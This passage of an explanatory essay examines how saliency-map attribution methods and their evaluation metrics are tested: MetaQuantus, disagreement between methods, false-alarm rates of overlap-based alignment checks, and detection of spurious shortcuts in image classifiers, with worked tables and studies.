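*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) tests metrics without deciding which maps are better. Its framework, MetaQuantus, changes the input or the network's weights, making either minor changes that leave the predicted class the same or disruptive ones that alter it. A good metric's scores should change little after a minor change and a lot after a disruptive one.

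MetaQuantus checks four things and averages them into a score between 0 and 1:

1. After a minor change, the metric's scores should have a similar distribution. The measure is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the scores before and after.
2. After a disruptive change, the distribution should differ, so the measure is one minus the p-value.
3. After a minor change, each attribution method should keep its rank.
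4. After a disruptive change, the maps should get worse scores.

The table gives some of the ImageNet results. Where there are two numbers, one comes from changing the input and the other from changing the weights.

| Metric | Methods that keep their rank after a minor change | Maps that score worse after a disruptive change | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping | 71%, 72% | 57%, 86% | 0.70 |
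| Randomization check | 95%, 97% | 54%, 72% | 0.70 |
| Energy score | 75%, 77% | 36%, 57% | 0.58 |
| Pointing game | 90%, 94% | 3%, 20% | 0.54 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 33%, 34% | 47%, 55% | 0.48 |

Faithfulness correlation is a version of the correlation test that removes groups of pixels. After a change too small to affect the prediction, it preserved the ranks of the experiment's three attribution methods no better than chance. Ranking three methods at random would keep a third of the ranks on average.

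The pointing game has the opposite fault. Its scores rarely got worse, even when the prediction changed. Hedström and colleagues attribute this to large annotations, which even a poor map can hit. On digits pasted onto larger backgrounds, where the annotations are smaller, one of the two figures rose to 53%, but the other stayed near zero. The pointing game is also a yes-or-no score, so a map that already missed the object can't score any lower. In a smaller experiment with vision transformers, the scores also rarely got worse.

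The overall scores are easy to misread. As a control, Hedström and colleagues included a metric that gives every map the same score. It passes both checks for minor changes and fails both for disruptive ones, so it averages 0.5, higher than faithfulness correlation and only slightly below the pointing game.

The fourth check is also questionable for faithfulness metrics. Scrambling a network's weights changes its gradient, but the result is still the exact gradient of the scrambled network. A map can faithfully describe a useless network, so a valid metric need not give that map a worse score.

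Hedström and colleagues also found that metrics of the same type tend to have similar results on the four checks, and they contrast this with the low correlations that Tomsett and colleagues reported. The two findings are compatible because two metrics can be equally stable and still rank the same maps in opposite orders. Hedström and colleagues say that reliability doesn't establish validity, which they consider an open question.

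### When the methods disagree

The choice of metric matters partly because attribution methods often give different maps. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen them disagree. Almost all thought the raw scores of different methods weren't comparable. They instead compared which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction.

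Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top $k$ features that two maps have in common:

$$\frac{|\text{top}_k(a) \cap \text{top}_k(b)|}{k}$$

Rank agreement counts only shared features that have the same rank in both maps. For Map A and Map B with $k = 3$, feature agreement is 2/3 because patches 1 and 2 are in the top three of both maps. Rank agreement is 1/3 because only patch 2 has the same rank in both.

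Feature agreement can look high simply because a dataset has few features. One of the datasets, COMPAS, has seven features about criminal defendants, and the main comparison used the top five. Any two sets of five out of seven share at least three, so feature agreement on COMPAS couldn't fall below 0.6.

On news articles, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On images, agreement depended on what the methods scored. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels.

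In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting maps and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead proposes training the model so that attribution methods agree more. This might make the maps less confusing, but methods that agree can still be wrong in the same way.

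### Should they agree at all?

Sarpong and Commey reply that many of these disagreements are to be expected, because methods such as the gradient and KernelSHAP compute different quantities. They propose checking first that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, then that both use the same baseline and the same definition of a missing feature, and then how much error comes from approximation. They count a disagreement as substantive only if it remains after these checks.

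On the COMPAS dataset, the gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The first pair measures how the output responds to small changes in the input, and the second measures each feature's contribution relative to a baseline.

Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that faithfulness, stability and usefulness to people are different quantities. Even two metrics of faithfulness can measure different things, as sufficiency and comprehensiveness do in the film review with "superb" and "moving". Huang and Chan use this difference to interpret their curves as showing whether a method finds a small set of sufficient words or covers the evidence broadly.

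*DocXEval* (October 2026), a study of multimodal models that interpret documents, found a similar pattern. Five faithfulness metrics, including AOPC, sufficiency and faithfulness correlation, ranked attribution methods in much the same way. Infidelity and one version of monotonicity did not correlate with any of the other metrics, which for infidelity may be because it is sensitive to the scale of the scores. The strong agreement among the five is more encouraging than the CIFAR-10 results, but it concerns the ranking of methods, and metrics that rank methods similarly can still disagree about individual maps.

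Differences in what the metrics measure can't explain all of these results. Faithfulness correlation lost its ranking of three methods after a negligible change, although it was still measuring the same thing. Comprehensiveness failed to put a real map ahead of random scores in a quarter of the pairs. The effect of the replacement colour is a borderline case. Tests that use mean and random colours arguably define "missing" differently and so measure different things. If so, a faithfulness score means little unless the researcher states the colour.

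### What to report with a score

Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution methods. Three items specify the question: the model and output, the features and how the map displays them, and the baseline. Four specify the method: what counts as a missing feature, the path or sampling scheme, the axioms the method satisfies, and the approximation error along with any random seeds. The last three cover the evidence: a randomization check, at least one metric of faithfulness and one of stability, and the failures to expect in that setting.

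The checklist is more thorough about maps than about scores. One of its model answers reports an insertion score of 0.74 for Integrated Gradients, without the starting image used in the test, the spread across images or the score of a random map. A reader can't tell from this whether 0.74 is good. Tomsett and colleagues recommend using several metrics, testing different versions of each and investigating the sources of variation. Together with the other results, this suggests that a report of scores should include:

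- the full recipe of the metric, including the replacement value, the order and amount of removal, and the treatment of negative scores
- the scores of a random map and an edge detector under the same recipe
- the distribution of scores over the inputs, and the share of inputs on which one method beats another
- the results of at least one metric that asks a different question, including any that contradict the main result
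- the model and data behind the scores, since rankings may not carry over to others

A claim about a single map needs a comparison on the same image. Tomsett and colleagues scored 100 random pixel orders for every image and used their average as a baseline. Those 100 scores could also show how a single map ranks against random orders on the same image. If the map beats 99 of them, the image's fragility can't explain the result, because the random orders were scored on the same image. A good average for the method is little reason to trust a map that beats only 60.

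## Does low overlap on one input show a misaligned decision?

A classifier correctly labels a photograph "sheep", but its saliency map peaks on the grass. An alignment check would flag this decision as made for the wrong reason. The overlap score alone can't show whether the flag is right, because it doesn't measure what the classifier used or whether the map is faithful.

| | The map is faithful | The map points to the wrong region |
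|---|---|---|
| The model used the sheep | high overlap | low overlap |
| The model used the grass | low overlap | high overlap |

High and low overlap each appear in two cells, so the score alone can't show which row the decision belongs to. The right-hand column covers only errors that move the map's weight across the edge of the annotation. If a map highlighted the sheep's legs when the model had relied on its head, the map would also be wrong, but the overlap would stay high.

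To rule out the cases in the right-hand column, a developer needs evidence that the map is faithful for this photograph, not just a good average score for the attribution method.

### When the annotation is at fault

The table also depends on people having marked all the valid evidence and nothing else. If they left some out, a sound decision can get a low score, as in the tennis picture from *GLIMPSE*.

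The question there was what type of court the picture showed, and the vision-language model correctly answered clay. The highlighted surface is surely better evidence of clay than the player is. Another question was whether the people in a boat were going forward or backward. Humans had attended to the body of the boat, but the map highlighted the oars and the splash, and the model again answered correctly.

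These explanations are plausible, but they assume that the maps are right. Recolouring the court or covering the oars and asking the model again would test whether it used them. On average, errors in the maps seem to account for some of the disagreement, because the model probably relied on the regions people chose somewhat more than the maps suggested. In deletion tests, where lower is better, removing the 30% of patches that people had attended to most gave a score of 0.589, compared with 0.617 for the patches *GLIMPSE* ranked highest. The regions people chose also did better in the insertion test.

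The choice of attribution method made a much larger difference. For the same model, the average rank correlation between the maps and human attention ranged from −0.153 to 0.250 across six methods or variants. An earlier study found a correlation of −0.20 with another method and concluded that such models focus on different regions than people do. *GLIMPSE* attributes that result to the method, though the two studies also used different models and possibly different questions.

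An annotation can also include a shortcut, like the red colour in the apple example, and then the check never flags a model for using it. Widening an annotation to include missing evidence can introduce this fault. The maps of Bang and colleagues' biased smile detector often highlighted hair or eyebrows, both of which reveal hair colour. If the annotation covered the whole face, as they suggest, a map that peaked on an eyebrow would count as agreement.

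### How often a flag is right

Even with a perfect annotation, a fairly accurate map can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a model relies on the background in 10% of its decisions and on the object in the rest. Suppose also that the map's peak falls in the wrong region 15% of the time, whichever of the two the model used. For 1,000 decisions, the expected results are:

| | Flagged (peak on the background) | Not flagged (peak on the object) | Total |
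|---|---|---|---|
| Model used the background | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Model used the object | 135 | 765 | 900 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

The check flags 220 of the 1,000 decisions (22%), and only 85 of those flags (39%) are right. Most flags are wrong because sound decisions are nine times as common as faulty ones, so a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. Still, the probability that the model used the background rises from 10% to 39% with a flag and falls to about 2% without one.

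The result changes if the map errs mostly in one direction. Suppose the attribution method tends to highlight objects, so that it wrongly points to the background in only 2% of sound decisions but wrongly points to the object in half of the faulty ones. The check then flags 68 decisions, of which 50 (74%) are faulty, but it misses the other 50 faulty decisions. A developer who looked only at how often the flags were right would not see those misses and would prefer this method.

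Bang and colleagues' two smile detectors show how little one miss can reveal, since the biased detector's map always missed the mouth and the unbiased one's missed it 73.7% of the time. Suppose a developer has one of these detectors and thinks each is equally likely. After a single miss, the probability that it is the biased one is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.737} \approx 58\%$$

Ten misses on ten random photographs would raise it to about 95%. That would be good evidence about which detector the developer has, but it wouldn't establish what the detector used in any one photograph. Few developers have a sound model whose miss rate they can use for comparison.

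### Averaging and correcting for error

Averaging over many images makes the result more stable. In the example with 1,000 decisions, the share of flagged decisions has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for 10,000 decisions. But the share settles at 22%, even though the model relies on the background in only 10% of its decisions.

The mistakes don't cancel out even if they are random. Let $b$ be the share of decisions based on the background and $e$ the map's error rate. The expected share of flags is

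$$f = b(1-e) + (1-b)e$$

This equals $b$ only if the map makes no errors or exactly half of the decisions are faulty. When fewer than half are faulty, false alarms outnumber missed faults, and the average makes the model look worse than it is.

If the error rate is known, the formula can be reversed:

$$b = \frac{f-e}{1-2e} = \frac{0.22-0.15}{0.70} = 0.10$$

The correction recovers the right share for the dataset, but it doesn't identify which 85 of the 220 flags are correct. It also depends heavily on the assumed error rate. If the developer assumed a rate of 10%, the same 22% flag rate would imply that the model used the background in 15% of its decisions. An assumed rate of 20% would imply about 3%.

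A known-answer test on a similar network could be used to estimate the error rate $e$, preferably separately for each direction of error. But the planted feature in such a test may be easier to find than the real one, and attribution methods can behave quite differently on different architectures. Many estimates of $e$ will therefore be too rough for the correction to help much.

The check can also rank two models wrongly if their maps have different error rates. Suppose a second model relies on the background in 15% of its decisions, but its maps are wrong only 5% of the time. The check flags 18.5% of its decisions, compared with 22% for the first model, so the second model looks better aligned even though it relies on the background more often. If both models' maps had the same error rate, the check would rank the models correctly but understate the gap between them.

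### Looking for a shortcut nobody has named

An alignment check would be particularly valuable if it could expose a shortcut the developer had never thought of. Bang and colleagues say their check can do this, and it did expose the network that relied on a coloured square, though nobody had marked the square.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They ask whether a saliency map could alert an engineer who receives a network for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the corner of the X-ray.

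They trained networks to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands, to grade arthritis from X-rays of knees and to recognize ten breeds of dog. In each case they added an artificial signal to the training images of one class. The signal was a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. They then measured how far the network depended on it:

1. Take images without the signal that the network doesn't assign to the chosen class.
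2. Add the signal to each image.
3. Record how often the prediction switches to the chosen class.

They kept a network as defective if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every signal and class. This test doesn't use a saliency map, so it gives independent evidence of what the networks depended on.

They compared maps using SSIM, treating scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. The table gives their results for bone age.

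| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective network's map and the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network's map and the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Both networks' maps of images without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Defective network's map and the blurred area | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

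The first row shows that the methods can highlight a visible tag when the network relies on it, but the second suggests that they often do so when it doesn't. On the dog pictures, the normal network's gradient map was slightly closer to the tag than the defective network's (0.76 compared with 0.71). An alignment check could therefore flag a sound network whenever a tag appears in the picture. Some of this highlighting could be correct, though, because the test counts only changes in the predicted class, and a normal network may still respond a little to the tag.

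The third row represents an engineer who has only untagged X-rays. If both networks give similar maps for these, she can't detect the problem from the maps. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the unknown signal. The figure of 0.75 for guided backpropagation supports this. For the other three methods, the similarity is weak by the researchers' own standard, so the maps did differ. To tell whether that difference is a warning sign, we would need to compare it with the difference between maps from two normal networks trained from different starting points.

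Even when the images contained the blur, none of the four methods produced a map that was more than weakly similar to the blurred area on any of the three datasets. An annotation that excludes the background can't help much if the map doesn't highlight the background when the network depends on it.

### What people and software noticed

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. Only some received a warning about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings from people who saw SmoothGrad maps and from a control group that saw only the predictions.

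| | Normal model, no warning | Defective model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

A rating of 3 isn't a rejection, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations they tested let unwarned participants conclusively reject the defective model. But the people who saw maps rated it one point lower than the normal model, while the control group rated the two equally, so the maps seem to have raised some doubt. The warning didn't add to that doubt. The only group that clearly rejected the defective model, with a median rating of 2, had been warned and saw concept scores, which measure how sensitive a class is to a concept that a person has chosen in advance, such as the tag.

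Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that maps can contain evidence of a shortcut that people don't see. For each of three signals, they trained 100 networks with a shortcut and 100 without, using pictures of simple generated shapes. They then trained a separate classifier to tell from a single Integrated Gradients map whether the network had a shortcut, and tested it on maps from new networks.

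This classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one dataset, depending on the signal, and at least 98% on the other. It did almost as well on pictures in the second dataset that didn't contain the signal and belonged to classes unrelated to it, although the maps for these pictures had no obvious sign that a person could use.

This is good evidence that a shortcut can leave traces throughout a network's maps, but it doesn't solve the engineer's problem. The second classifier was trained on 70 networks known to have the same shortcut, so it wasn't detecting an unknown one. An overlap score could also miss the traces, because they may have little to do with where the map's peak falls.

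Cardozo and colleagues also criticize the use of SSIM. In a test with invented maps, random noise scored 0.965 for finding the known signal, while an ideal map scored 1. Adebayo and colleagues had estimated the similarity of two random images at below 0.001. Presumably the score depends heavily on how the maps are scaled. This makes the exact numbers in the bone-age table hard to interpret, though it doesn't affect the user study.

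### Why the two studies disagree

An unknown shortcut means something different in each study. In Bang and colleagues' study, the developer doesn't know that the coloured square is the shortcut, but every test image contains one. In the harshest version of Adebayo and colleagues' test, the engineer has no images that contain the tag. A map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image, so the alignment check would probably have failed there too.

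The engineer's test set might fall between these extremes. If a tag appears in only 2% of the X-rays, it can lower the average explanation alignment by at most 0.02, which a developer could easily overlook. Sorting the individual scores would be more useful than averaging them, since the tagged X-rays might then appear together near the bottom.

The coloured square was also an easy shortcut to find because it was small, visible and always in the same corner. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports a similar success with an inserted patch, using a related map that traces predictions back to the training data. As the patch became more common in training, a growing share of the most important pixels fell inside it. A blurred background has no distinct region like this, and the attribution methods did badly on it even when the researchers knew where to look.

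The annotation also accounts for part of the difference. Marking the digit defines which evidence is legitimate, so anything outside it can be flagged as suspicious. The participants in the user study had no such marks and had to judge the maps by eye. Having these marks is an advantage of alignment checks, and they would probably have helped with the tag. But digits on a black background are unusually easy to annotate, and it's less clear what to mark for a smile.

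The two studies are therefore compatible. An alignment check can find an unsuspected shortcut if the test images contain it, it is visible and outside the annotation, and the map highlights it. A developer can check some of these conditions but can't know whether an unsuspected shortcut meets them.

Another approach is to look for patterns in the maps without using annotations. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) describes earlier work that grouped similar maps and found shortcuts without knowing in advance what they were. A person still has to inspect the groups, and *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) points out that combining maps across a dataset assumes that a shortcut stays in roughly the same place. This is often true of a hospital tag but not of a faucet or a patch of snow.

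### Checks that could confirm a flag

A flag suggests a hypothesis, for instance that the classifier labeled this picture "sheep" because of the grass. The most direct test is to edit the picture so that the grass changes and the sheep doesn't. If the label changes when the developer replaces the grass with a beach, the classifier probably depended on the grass. If the label stays the same on several unrelated backgrounds, the flag was probably a false alarm.

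The developer should also paste the sheep into a different meadow. If the label disappears there too, the cause may be the cut edges or another editing artefact. Testing the meadow without the sheep also helps. If the classifier still predicts "sheep", the background alone is enough to produce that label. This test is similar to Adebayo and colleagues' test of adding a tag and watching the prediction. These experiments change the classifier's input, so they don't depend on the map being right.

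Suppose such a background test gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, independently of the map's errors. Applied to the 220 flags in the example, it would confirm about 88, of which 81 (92%) would be faulty decisions. It would also wrongly clear about four faulty decisions, and the 15 that the map never flagged would still be missed.

A developer can also measure accuracy on data in which the suspected shortcut no longer predicts the label, such as photographs in which sheep and goats appear on grass equally often. A large drop in accuracy shows that the model depends on the correlation, as it did for Bang and colleagues' shortcut networks. This test evaluates the model as a whole, so it can't confirm whether the model used the shortcut on one particular photograph. The developer also has to guess what the shortcut is, but the flagged images can suggest one.

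*Hide and Seek* (2026) uses the same kind of data to test attribution methods. It trains classifiers with an injected shortcut at rates from 0% to 100%. As the shortcut becomes more common, accuracy on data without it falls further behind accuracy on data with it, so a good method should give less weight to the real concepts in the picture. If a method passes this test, a developer has some reason to trust its maps for a similar network, though it could still be wrong about an individual image.

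Comparing several attribution methods is easier, because it requires no new images. If two methods each have an error rate of 15% and their errors are independent, 78% of the decisions that both flag will be faulty, compared with 39% for one method alone. But the errors are unlikely to be independent. Three of the four methods in Adebayo and colleagues' study are closely related versions of the gradient, and all four produced maps for the normal networks that had some similarity to the tag. In the worst case, the second method makes all the same mistakes as the first, and the figure stays at 39%.

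Agreement between different kinds of method, such as occlusion and Integrated Gradients, is more convincing than agreement between two gradient methods. If the methods disagree, the flag may depend on the choice of map, which is useful for the developer to know. Neither agreement nor disagreement can replace a test on the model itself. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* maps shortcuts and then intervenes inside the trained network to test whether acting on the mapped regions changes its performance.

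### If a flag is only a reason to look

Defenders of alignment checks can reply that a flag is meant to pick out a decision for a person to examine, not to prove that the decision is misaligned. On this view, it doesn't matter much that 61% of the flags are wrong, as long as misaligned decisions are more common among the flagged ones than in a random sample.

In the example, flagged decisions are more likely than random ones to be based on the background. Someone who examined 220 random decisions would expect to find 22 based on the background, while the 220 flagged decisions include 85, almost four times as many for the same effort. This is a strong reason to use overlap scores to sort decisions, which is how *Shared Interest* used them.

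The defence works only if the person can tell a true flag from a false one. A radiologist who sees a highlighted tag can't do this by looking more closely at the map, because the map itself may be wrong. She needs to test the classifier, for instance by covering the tag and running the classifier on the image again. Without a test like this, examining the flagged cases may only make her more confident in whatever the maps suggest.

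She also needs to look at some decisions with high overlap, because they include the cases where the map wrongly points to the object and all the cases where the shortcut lies inside the annotation.

The reply doesn't apply when nobody examines the flagged decisions. Explanation alignment grades the model directly on them, and Saliency-R1 uses overlap as a training reward. Every false alarm then lowers the grade or the reward. For example, a model that answers correctly by using the surface of a tennis court loses credit because people looked at the player.
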